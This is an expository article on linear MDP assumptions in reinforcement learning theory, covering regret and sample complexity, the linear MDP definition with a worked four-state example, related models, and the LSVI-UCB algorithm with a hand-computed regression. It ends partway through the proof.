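# Linear MDP assumptions in reinforcement learning theory and how far they fit practical problems

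## Markov decision processes, features and sample efficiency

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts in an environment it does not fully know, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that applications include games, robotics, power systems, healthcare and the later stages of training large language models.

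Much of the theory concerns how much experience the program needs. Theorists now know the answer almost exactly for environments with only a few possible situations. Realistic environments have far too many situations for those results to be useful, so theorists assume some structure, very commonly linearity. Under this assumption, a fairly short list of features describes each situation and action, and the environment's random behaviour, or at least the long-run value of each action, is a weighted sum of those features. How much the assumption helps, and how often it holds, depends on exactly which quantity is linear, which takes some notation to state precisely.

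### States, actions and values

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the episodic version, the learner interacts with the environment in episodes of H steps. At step h the environment is in a state s. The learner picks an action a and receives a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a maze, the state is the learner's cell, the actions are moves to neighbouring cells, and a slippery floor would make the transitions random. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Other versions run forever and either discount later rewards or average the rewards over time. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) cover all three versions in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement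 learning*.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For each step and state it gives an action π_h(s), or more generally a probability for each action. The value V^π_h(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end of the episode when the learner starts in s and follows π. The action-value Q^π_h(s,a) is the same expectation, except that the learner first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π only afterwards. For a policy that picks a single action in each state, the Bellman equation ties the two together one step at a time:

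Q^π_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s,a) V^π_{h+1}(s′), with V^π_h(s) = Q^π_h(s, π_h(s)) and V^π_{H+1} = 0.

For the best policy the corresponding relation is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s,a) max_{a′} Q*_{h+1}(s′,a′), with Q*_{H+1} = 0.

Every finite MDP has at least one policy that attains the best value from every state at every step, and Q* is its action-value function. A learner that knows Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q* value in each state, without knowing the transition probabilities. Many linear assumptions therefore concern Q* or related functions rather than the transitions.

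A learner that knows the transition probabilities can compute Q* by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. Suppose that in state x at the last step, one action gives a reward of 0.2 and another gives 0.9. Then x has value 0.9 at that step. If an action one step earlier gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to x half of the time, and otherwise to a state with value 0, then that action has value 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

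The right-hand side of the optimality equation can be applied to any function f, not just Q*. If f is an estimate of Q* at step h+1, then r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s,a) max_{a′} f(s′,a′) is an estimate of Q* at step h. This operation is called the Bellman operator, or one-step backup. A learner has only estimates of Q*, so how the backup changes a linear estimate can matter as much as whether Q* is linear.

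### Lost reward and required data

A learner that starts without the transition probabilities will act badly for a while, and regret measures the cost. If the learner plays policy π^k in episode k, starting from state s^k_1, then after K episodes

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V*_1(s^k_1) − V^{π^k}_1(s^k_1) ],

which is the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy. An episode pays at most H, so regret never exceeds HK. A learner stuck with a poor policy has regret proportional to K, while regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Many papers count steps instead of episodes and write T = HK.

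Sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of single transitions, a learner needs before it can output a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. This kind of guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, prefers PAC guarantees to regret bounds where mistakes are serious, as in a clinical trial that cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. However, a guarantee about the final policy does not by itself limit the harm done during learning.

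The two measures are closely related. If we run an algorithm for K episodes and pick one of its K policies at random, the expected loss of that policy is the expected regret divided by K. If the expected regret is at most C√K, the expected loss is therefore at most C/√K, which falls to ε after C²/ε² episodes. Chen and colleagues turn this into a high-probability statement with an additional factor that depends on δ.

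### How the data arrive

In online learning, the learner plays whole episodes. It can see what happens in a remote corner of the maze only by finding a way there, so in some episodes it must explore instead of exploiting what it already knows.

A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state-action pair the learner chooses. The learner can therefore sample from a hard-to-reach state many times without having to reach it first. The samples are also statistically independent, which makes the proofs easier.

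Offline learning uses only a fixed dataset that another policy collected earlier, so success depends on the data's coverage. Steier measures coverage by the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the optimal policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite, and without further assumptions, more data from the same source will not help.

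A simulator can imitate an episode, so anything learnable online is also learnable with a simulator, and an impossibility proof that allows a simulator also covers online learning. Neither implication holds in reverse. For small finite MDPs, the choice of setting hardly affects the number of transitions needed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that about SAH⁴/ε² transitions suffice online, and no algorithm can improve on that order even with a simulator. Under some linear assumptions, the number needed does differ between the two settings.

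### What learning costs without structure

Suppose the learner knows nothing about how states relate to one another. This is the tabular setting, in which the learner in effect fills in a table with one entry per state and action. The best regret that any algorithm can guarantee across all such MDPs is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of HK and

√(SAH³K) = √(H²SAT).

Earlier work had established the lower bound, but algorithms matched it only after many episodes. For the best-known of them, UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the guarantee required about S³AH³ episodes. Zhang and colleagues modified another algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, so that its regret matches the lower bound for every K from 1 upwards. Because the lower bound depends on S, no algorithm can avoid that dependence in the worst case.

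The same symbols mean different things in different papers. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the optimal rate as √(HSAT), but their T counts episodes and their rewards add up to at most 1 per episode. Multiplying by H to undo that scaling, and writing K for the number of episodes, gives √(SAH³K) again. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) uses the exact expression √(H²SAT) as the bound for a different case, where transitions are the same at every step and T again counts episodes.

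Chen and colleagues give a heuristic argument for why S appears in UCB-VI's regret bound. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step, and inflates each estimate to allow for uncertainty. After N visits to a combination, the inflation is about √(variance/N), where the variance is that of the next state's value. Regret is roughly the sum of these inflations over all visits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the square root of Σ 1/N times the square root of the summed variances. For a single combination, Σ 1/N grows only logarithmically with the number of visits, so over all combinations it is about SAH. The variances within one episode sum to at most H² in expectation, so over K episodes they sum to about KH². The product is √(SAH) × √(KH²) = √(SAH³K). The bound depends on S because each state has its own counter, and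 a visit to one state gives the algorithm no information about any other.

A system with twenty on/off switches has about a million states. With 10 actions, episodes of 100 steps, and a target within 1 unit of the best total reward (at most 100), the formula SAH³/ε² gives 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ten more switches multiply that by about a thousand. If one of the state variables is a continuous sensor reading, S is infinite and so is the bound.

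A learner could avoid dependence on S by ignoring states and searching over action sequences, but there are A^H of them. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock", a chain in which one of two actions at each step leads onward, the other effectively ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner choosing actions uniformly at random needs on the order of 2^H episodes to see the reward once. But the lock has only H+2 states, so an algorithm that explores deliberately, such as UCB-VI, solves it in polynomial time.

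The trajectory-tree method, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2000, is a more refined version of blind search. Chaudhry and Ren describe it in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade. The learner acts at random for whole episodes, then reweights the same episodes to estimate the value of every policy in a candidate set F. This takes about A^H log|F|/ε² samples, regardless of the number of states S. The factor A^H arises because a random episode agrees with any given policy at all H steps with probability only 1/A^H, which is one in 10¹⁰⁰ in the example with 10 actions and 100 steps. Without assumptions on the MDP, this factor is unavoidable. In a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one unknown leaf, no algorithm can do much better than trying the leaves one by one. The tree has about 2^H states, so the tabular bound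 is also exponential in H.

### Features, and the comparison with regression

The solution is to let experience in one state inform predictions in another. A feature map φ does this by turning each state-action pair into a vector φ(s,a) of d numbers. For a robot, these might be its speed, its distance to the nearest wall and the angle of the next turn. A function is linear in the features if it has the form f(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), a weighted sum with one weight per feature. Chaudhry and Ren trace the idea to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess and to work by Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959.

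Linearity alone does not restrict the problem, because every function of state-action pairs is linear if each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The feature dimension d then equals SA, the number of state-action pairs, and the learner gains nothing over the tabular case. The assumption helps only when d is much smaller than SA.

In ordinary supervised learning, a small d is enough for sample-efficient learning. If a label y equals w·x plus noise, least-squares regression on n independent samples has a typical prediction error of about √(d/n), so about d/ε² samples reduce the error to ε. The number of possible inputs x does not affect this. Chaudhry and Ren attribute this to data reuse, meaning that one dataset can test every candidate w at once.

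This still holds when the learner chooses its own data, provided episodes last a single step. With H = 1 the problem is a linear bandit, in which the learner picks an action, sees a noisy reward whose mean is linear in the features, and starts again. Dani, Hayes and Kakade showed in 2008 that regret in this setting is about d√T, regardless of the number of actions. The learner can also still reuse data. If w* is the true weight vector and the learner collects data with a policy g, the average gap between the predictions of a candidate w and the observed rewards equals (w − w*)·(the average feature vector under g). The learner can therefore check every candidate with one batch of data, at least along the directions in feature space that g covers.

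With more than one step, the actions at early steps determine which states turn up later, so a regression that is accurate on average over the states in the data may be inaccurate on the states that an improved policy would visit. The regression labels also contain estimation error, because estimating Q* at step h requires the value of the next state, and the learner has only its own estimate of Q* at step h+1. Errors in that estimate enter the labels at step h, where the maximum over actions tends to select overestimates, and then carry over into the labels at step h−1. Foster and Rakhlin warn that, in general, small errors in an estimate of Q can make the resulting policy exponentially worse.

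A learner is sample-efficient if the number of interactions it needs is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and independent of S. This is a looser standard than the d/ε² of regression. Such a learner exists when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, as in a linear MDP. If only Q* is linear, some problems require exponentially many samples.

Sample efficiency is a statistical property that doesn't account for running time. An algorithm is computationally efficient if its running time is also polynomial. A small dataset may contain enough information to identify a good policy even when finding that policy requires searching through exponentially many candidates. In the tabular setting, UCB-VI is polynomial in both samples and running time. With function approximation, this is no longer guaranteed, and Steier cautions that of two problems with similar sample complexity,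 one may have a polynomial-time algorithm and the other none. Lower bounds on samples are also stronger results than lower bounds on running time, because they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, while lower bounds on running time usually depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

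## What the linear MDP assumption requires

In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and the mean rewards are both weighted sums of the same d known features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the version that later papers usually adopt. For every step h there are d signed measures over states, μ_h = (μ_h^(1), …, μ_h^(d)), and a vector θ_h of d numbers such that, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

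P_h(s′ | s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩.

The angle brackets denote the dot product. A signed measure is like a probability distribution, except that its values may be negative and its total need not be 1. With finitely many states, μ_h(s′) is a vector of d numbers attached to the next state s′. The learner knows the feature map φ but not μ_h or θ_h.

The definition also limits the scale of these quantities by requiring ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1, ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d and ‖Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′)‖ ≤ √d. Without such bounds, one could multiply φ by ten and divide μ_h and θ_h by ten without changing the environment, so a regret bound that depends on the size of the weights would be meaningless. *Linear MDPs*, a set of lecture slides by Brantley and Kakade, uses a stronger bound on μ_h, which requires ‖Σ_{s′} f(s′) μ_h(s′)‖ to be at most √d times the largest absolute value of f for every function f of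 the next state. The proofs need these weighted sums to be bounded, and a bound on the plain total is not enough because positive and negative amounts can cancel in it.

The reward has only d unknown numbers per step, but μ_h has a separate vector of d numbers for every possible next state, which makes S × d unknowns. For the system of twenty switches, with about a million states, ten features leave about ten million unknowns in μ_h per step. An unrestricted transition table would have far more, with S²A entries, or about 10¹³ with ten actions. But the number of unknowns in μ_h still grows with S, and in a continuous state space it can be infinite even though d is finite. Jin and colleagues point out that no algorithm can then guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole next-state distribution from a finite sample. A sample-efficient learner must therefore work without such an estimate.

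### Why expected values are linear

A learner can do without the full distribution because it only needs expected values. Let V be any bounded function of the next state. Then

E[V(s′) | s,a] = Σ_{s′} ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ V(s′) = ⟨φ(s,a), Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) V(s′)⟩ = ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩,

where w = Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) V(s′), or ∫ V dμ_h when the states are continuous. The features φ(s,a) do not depend on s′, so they come out of the sum, and that is the whole proof. The vector w has d entries and is the same for every state and action. Once V is fixed, the S × d unknowns collapse to d.

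The argument does not require V to be linear or even smooth. Brantley and Kakade emphasise this because the functions that arise in learning involve a maximum over actions, and an exploring algorithm may also add a bonus and cap the result at H. The expectation of such a function is still exactly linear in φ. If V lies between 0 and H, their bound on μ_h gives ‖w‖ ≤ H√d.

The action-values of every policy are therefore linear. For a policy π, the Bellman equation adds the reward to the expected value of the next state, and both terms are linear in φ:

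Q^π_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), w^π_h⟩, with w^π_h = θ_h + ∫ V^π_{h+1} dμ_h.

Q* is linear too, because it equals Q^π when π is an optimal policy. The one-step backup of any function f is also linear, because the maximum of f over actions is a function of the next state. A linear MDP therefore satisfies linear Q^π-realisability, linear Q*-realisability and linear Bellman completeness.

Jin and colleagues also proved a partial converse for the backup under a fixed policy, which uses the policy's own action at the next state instead of the maximum. If there are finitely many states, every state has two actions with different features, and every policy's backup of every linear function is linear, then the transitions must be linear in φ. For any state x, the proof uses a weight vector w for which w·φ differs by exactly 1 between two actions in x, and two policies that choose these two actions in x but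 agree everywhere else. Subtracting one policy's backup of w·φ from the other's cancels the rewards and the contributions of all next states except x, which leaves P_h(x | s,a). Both backups are linear in φ, so P_h(x | s,a) is too. An assumption weaker than linear transitions therefore cannot guarantee linear backups for every policy.

For finite MDPs, the condition on transitions can be stated as a matrix factorisation. The transitions at step h form a matrix with one row for each of the SA state-action pairs and one column for each of the S next states. Brantley and Kakade observe that this matrix is the product of the SA × d feature matrix and a d × S matrix of the entries of μ_h, so its rank is at most d. Each row of the transition matrix, the next-state distribution of one state-action pair, is therefore a weighted sum of the d rows of the second matrix. Any transition matrix of rank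 d can be factored this way, but the linear MDP assumption also requires the learner to know the feature matrix in advance and the rewards to be linear in the same features.

### A worked example

Take four states, s₁ to s₄, two actions, L and R, and episodes of two steps with the same transitions and rewards at both. There are two base distributions over the four states:

μ^(1) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and μ^(2) = (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

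The features are mixing weights. For instance, action R in s₁ has φ = (0.5, 0.5), so the next-state distribution is half of μ^(1) plus half of μ^(2), which is (0.25, 0.35, 0.15, 0.25). We set θ = (0, 1), so the reward equals the weight on μ^(2).

Let the policy π choose R in s₁ and s₃, and L in s₂ and s₄. At the second and last step its value in each state is just the reward of the chosen action, which gives V^π_2 = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4). The average of V^π_2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 under μ^(1) and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.48 under μ^(2). The weight vector for the first step is therefore

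w^π_1 = (0, 1) + (0.35, 0.48) = (0.35, 1.48).

The table compares two calculations of Q^π_1. The direct one adds the reward to the expected value of V^π_2 under the next-state probabilities. The other takes the dot product of φ and w^π_1.

| State, action | φ | Next-state probabilities | Reward + expected value | ⟨φ, w^π_1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, L | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0 + 0.350 = 0.350 | 0.350 |
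| s₁, R | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.35, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.5 + 0.415 = 0.915 | 0.915 |
| s₂, L | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.40, 0.44, 0.06, 0.10) | 0.2 + 0.376 = 0.576 | 0.576 |
| s₂, R | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.20, 0.32, 0.18, 0.30) | 0.6 + 0.428 = 1.028 | 1.028 |
| s₃, L | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.41, 0.09, 0.15) | 0.3 + 0.389 = 0.689 | 0.689 |
| s₃, R | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.10, 0.26, 0.24, 0.40) | 0.8 + 0.454 = 1.254 | 1.254 |
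| s₄, L | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.30, 0.38, 0.12, 0.20) | 0.4 + 0.402 = 0.802 | 0.802 |
| s₄, R | (0, 1) | (0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | 1 + 0.480 = 1.480 | 1.480 |

Two numbers determine all eight action-values. Given only the values of L in s₁ and R in s₄, a learner could read off w^π_1 and compute the other six, including those of actions it had never tried.

The policy π in this example is not linear in any useful sense, yet Q^π is exactly linear. R puts more weight on μ^(2) than L does in every state, so a policy that maximises a linear function of the features picks R everywhere or L everywhere, apart from ties, whereas π alternates between them. Jin and colleagues note more generally that their assumption concerns how the environment generates data, unlike the linear-policy assumption in much of the earlier literature.

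### Features and environment must fit together

The example works because each feature vector consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1. With the same base distributions, an action with φ = (0.6, 0.3) would have "probabilities" of (0.30, 0.36, 0.09, 0.15), which sum to 0.9. An action with φ = (0.9, −0.1) would have (0.45, 0.43, −0.03, −0.05), which includes two negative entries and sums to 0.8. Both feature vectors satisfy the norm bound, but no environment could have these transition probabilities.

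In general, ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ must be non-negative for every next state and sum to 1 over next states. This must hold for every state-action pair, including those the learner never visits. The condition on the sum forces all feature vectors to lie on a single flat surface of dimension d − 1, as Jin and colleagues note. In the example, the surface is the line on which the two features sum to 1. Suitable measures μ_h therefore do not exist for every choice of features. Feature vectors made up of a robot's speed, its distance to a wall and the angle of the next turn, for instance, will not usually lie on such a surface. Adding a constant feature fixes that problem, but it does not ensure that the probabilities are non-negative or correct. Linear bandits have no transitions, so they can use any bounded feature vectors as long as the mean reward is linear in them.

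Individual features may still be negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) contains an example with N states in which each action is a list of d − 1 entries, each +1 or −1. The feature vector is that list followed by a 1, all divided by √d. For every next state s′, μ_h(s′) is zero except for its last entry, which is √d/N. The dot product is therefore 1/N for every action, so the next state is uniformly random and the action affects only the reward.

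The tabular MDP is a special case with one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA. Each pair's entry of μ_h is its next-state distribution, and its entry of θ_h is its reward. Summing μ_h over next states gives a vector of SA ones, whose norm is √(SA) = √d, the largest value the norm bound allows. Every finite MDP is therefore a linear MDP for some feature map.

In the simplex case, which includes the worked example, every feature vector has non-negative entries that sum to 1, and each μ_h^(i) can be any probability distribution. The environment then behaves as if it first drew an index i with probability φ_i(s,a) and then drew the next state from μ_h^(i). Once i is known, the next state does not depend on the current state or action. If every feature vector puts all its weight on one index, the state-action pairs fall into d groups, and all pairs in a group share the same next-state distribution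 and reward. Some definitions require each μ_h^(i) to be a probability distribution, as *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does. Features must then sum to 1, which would rule out the example with signs as written.

### Models with similar names or formulas

The "linear" in "linear MDP" describes how transition probabilities depend on φ(s,a). The next state need not be a linear function of the current one. In the worked example, the states are only labels, so a linear function of the state would have no meaning. The feature map φ need not be linear either. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues remark that a designer may fix φ in advance or learn it, so it could be the output of a neural network.

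Several other models share part of the name or part of the formula.

| Model | Transitions | What the learner knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | P_h(s′ \| s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ | φ | μ_h, one vector per next state |
| Low-rank MDP | P_h(s′ \| s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩ | at most a set of candidate feature maps | φ and μ_h |
| Bilinear MDP | P(s′ \| s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′) | φ and ψ | the matrix M |
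| Linear mixture MDP | P(s′ \| s,a) = Σ_k λ_k P_k(s′ \| s,a) | the models P_1, …, P_K | the weights λ_k |
| Linear quadratic regulator | s′ = Fs + Ga + noise | the form of the equation | the matrices F and G |

A low-rank MDP has the same transition structure as a linear MDP, but the learner has to discover the features. This changes the learning problem a great deal, because the learner can no longer simply regress on a known φ(s,a). Some papers from 2019 also use "low-rank" for models with known features.

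The bilinear model is a linear MDP in which μ_h(s′) = Mψ(s′) for a known feature map ψ of next states. With ten features for state-action pairs and ten for next states, M has a hundred entries, however many states there are. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) analyse both the bilinear model and the general linear MDP in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The two models differ in memory requirements as well as statistically. In the bilinear case, a learner can store an estimate of M. A direct estimate of a general linear MDP's transitions needs one vector per state, so Lin, Magd and Vaswani keep non-zero vectors only for states that have occurred as next states in the data.

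A linear mixture MDP reverses the roles in the simplex case. In the worked example, the learner knows the mixing weights of every action and does not know the two base distributions. In a linear mixture MDP it has complete models of the environment, perhaps several imperfect simulators, and has to find the weights that combine them into the true one. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, studied a more flexible version in which the weights vary with the state and action:

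P(s′ | s,a) = Σ_k [Wφ(s,a)]_k P_k(s′ | s,a), with W an unknown K × d matrix.

The expected value of V is then Σ_k [Wφ(s,a)]_k E_k[V(s′) | s,a], where E_k is the expectation under model k. This is linear in the unknown W but generally not in φ(s,a), because each E_k also depends on the state and action. The simplest counterexample has one model and one feature that always equals 1. Every linear function of that feature is constant, but the model can be any MDP, so values can differ from state to state.

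If the distributions P_k do not depend on the current state and action, the formula reduces to a linear MDP with μ(s′) equal to the sum over k of P_k(s′) times the k-th row of W. Modi and colleagues therefore describe linear MDPs as a special case of their environments. But as learning problems, neither contains the other, because their algorithm must be given every P_k and an algorithm for linear MDPs need not be.

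The linear quadratic regulator is a standard model from control theory in which the state is a vector that evolves by a linear equation with coefficient matrices F and G, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. Jin and colleagues contrast it with their own model, the linear MDP, because the finitely many entries of F and G specify its dynamics completely. A linear MDP requires the probability of each next state to be a sum of d products, whereas the regulator's equation only makes the average next state linear in the state s and action a.

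### Where the definition comes from

Jin and colleagues attribute the linear MDP assumption to two earlier papers, but the main results of those papers concern linear value functions and do not assume linear transitions. In *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, Bradtke and Barto (1996) estimated the value of one fixed policy by fitting V(s) = φ(s)·θ with least squares. Their convergence theorems require linearly independent feature vectors and as many features as (non-terminal) states, and their experiments used five features for five states and fifty for fifty. With that many features, linearity imposes no restriction, as in the tabular case.

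Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, moved from evaluating a policy to approximating Q*, and allowed continuous states. They approximated Q* with a weighted sum of fixed functions. The transitions could take any form as long as the states visited under the learning policy settled quickly into a stable long-run pattern. Their algorithm converges to a function whose error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of a particular projection of Q* onto the set of such weighted sums, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee is weak if Q* is not close to any function in that set. These two papers supplied the linear regression and the linear value functions. Neither covers how a learner should explore or how much data it needs.

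Linear transitions became the central assumption in 2019. In *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, Yang and Wang (2019) assumed that the transition model is linear in the features. For discounted problems with a generative model, and under an extra condition on the features, they found an ε-optimal policy from about d/(ε²(1 − γ)³) sampled transitions, regardless of the number of states, and proved a matching lower bound. Their second paper that year, *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, removed the need for a generative model by assuming the bilinear form, so the learner only has to estimate a matrix. Jin and colleagues then dropped the bilinear form. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, explores online with no restrictions on μ_h beyond the conditions above, and its data requirement and running time are both polynomial.

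Theorists still extend this definition one complication at a time. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) credits the model to Yang and Wang and to Jin and colleagues, and applies it to problems in which an adversary sets the losses, which replace rewards. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise keeps the transition coefficients fixed while the loss coefficients change from episode to episode. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds its hard examples under "the standard linear-MDP norm bounds". Lin and colleagues replace total reward with concave functions of how often a policy visits each state-action pair, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when an attacker can steer a learner by tampering with its rewards.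 This popularity is evidence that the assumption is convenient for proofs, but not that real environments satisfy it, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that real environments often do not.

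## How the assumption yields a proof of sample efficiency

LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, is value iteration with two changes. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities needed to compute a Bellman backup, so the algorithm replaces the backup with a linear regression on past data. It then adds a bonus so that its estimates are too high rather than too low where data are scarce. The tabular algorithm UCB-VI uses the same principle, known as optimism. A learner that assumes each uncertain action is as good as the data allow will either collect a high reward or collect data showing that the action is worse than estimated.

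### The algorithm line by line

Before episode k, the learner has a record of k − 1 past episodes. For a given step h, let φ_τ, r_τ and s′_τ be the feature vector, reward and next state from episode τ. The algorithm starts with Q_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards from h = H to h = 1, computing

Λ_h = λI + Σ_{τ<k} φ_τ φ_τᵀ,

w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_{τ<k} φ_τ [r_τ + max_a Q_{h+1}(s′_τ, a)],

Q_h(s,a) = min{ w_h·φ(s,a) + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a)), H }.

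The first line is the d × d Gram matrix, which records the directions in feature space that the data cover. The term λI, usually with λ = 1, makes the matrix invertible.

The second line is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. The label for each past transition is its reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. That estimate changes each episode, so the algorithm has to relabel all its data and refit.

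The third line adds the bonus. Jin and colleagues interpret m = 1/(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ, which makes the bonus β/√m. Jamieson points out in *Linear MDPs and Online RL* that in the tabular case Λ_h is diagonal and φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ is 1/(λ + N), where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. The bonus therefore has the same form as the count-based bonus in UCB-VI. Truncating at H is harmless because no policy can earn more than H, and it keeps the bonuses from accumulating as the calculation moves backwards.

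The learner then plays the episode, taking the action with the largest Q_h(s,a) in each state it reaches. The bonuses steer it towards unfamiliar actions, so it never acts at random to explore.

The running time is of order d²AKT and the memory is of order d²H + dAT, and neither depends on S. Since T = HK, the running time grows with the square of the number of episodes. The algorithm spends most of this time recomputing the maximum over actions for every recorded next state.

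### One regression and bonus by hand

Take the four-state example from the previous section, with H = 2 and λ = 1. In three past episodes, the learner started in s₁, chose L, L and R in turn, and moved to s₁, s₂ and s₄ respectively. Suppose the backward pass has estimated the values of these three states at step 2 as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The optimal values are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the estimates are optimistic.

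| Episode | φ | Reward | Estimated next value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Gram matrix has rows (3.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25). Its determinant is 4, and its inverse has rows (0.3125, −0.0625) and (−0.0625, 0.8125). The sum of the feature vectors times their labels is (3.2, 1.0), and multiplying by the inverse gives w₁ = (0.9375, 0.6125). With β = 2, the estimates for the two actions in s₁ and the two in s₄ are as follows.

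| State, action | φ | w₁·φ | √(φᵀΛ₁⁻¹φ) | Q₁ after bonus and cap | Optimal value Q*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, L | (1, 0) | 0.938 | 0.559 | 2 (from 2.056) | 0.550 |
| s₁, R | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.775 | 0.500 | 1.775 | 1.205 |
| s₄, L | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.808 | 0.461 | 1.729 | 1.074 |
| s₄, R | (0, 1) | 0.613 | 0.901 | 2 (from 2.415) | 1.860 |

If the next episode starts in s₄, the regression alone would lead the learner to choose L, the worse action, but the bonus makes it choose R. R gets the largest bonus in the table because its value in s₄ depends entirely on the second feature, for which the data provide little information. In s₁ the bonus would lead the learner to choose L again, even though L is poor, and that visit would shrink the bonus. The bonus for R in s₁ is already smaller than the one for L, despite fewer visits, because R has a shorter feature vector that lies partly along the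 direction explored by choosing L.

All four final estimates exceed the optimal values. Without the bonus, the regression estimates are below the optimal values for three of the four pairs (all except L in s₁).

The value β = 2 is only for illustration. The proof sets β to a constant times dH√ι, where ι = log(2dT/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

### The regression target is exactly linear

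The proof begins with the property derived in the previous section, that in a linear MDP the expected value of any bounded function of the next state is linear in φ. Write V̂ for the learner's estimate max_a Q_{h+1}(·, a). The labels at step h then have mean

r_h(s,a) + E[V̂(s′) | s,a] = φ(s,a)·w̄, with w̄ = θ_h + ∫ V̂ dμ_h.

One weight vector w̄ therefore gives the correct mean for every state-action pair, including pairs that are not in the data.

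This has to hold for nonlinear functions because V̂ contains the bonus, which is not linear in φ. In the example, √(φᵀΛ₁⁻¹φ) is 0.559 at (1, 0) and 0.901 at (0, 1). A linear function would equal 0.730 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), but the expression equals 0.500 there. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees linear backups only for linear functions of the features, so Jamieson concludes that it cannot support this proof.

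Jin and colleagues observe that the proof needs linear backups only for functions of the form the algorithm produces, with a maximum, a bonus and a cap, rather than for every bounded function. Krishnamurthy (2022) makes the same point in *Exploration with linear function approximation*, but adds that even this weaker condition excludes the linear quadratic regulator.

If we assumed only that Q* is linear, the mean of the learner's labels need not be linear. Labels built from the optimal next-step values would have a linear mean, Q*_h, but the learner has to use its own estimate V̂, which differs from those values because of sampling error and the bonus.

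### The regression error is no larger than the bonus

Suppose for the moment that V̂ is a fixed function chosen before the data arrive. Each label equals its mean plus noise η_τ, and the error of the fitted value at any pair is

φᵀ(w_h − w̄) = φᵀΛ_h⁻¹ Σ φ_τ η_τ − λφᵀΛ_h⁻¹w̄.

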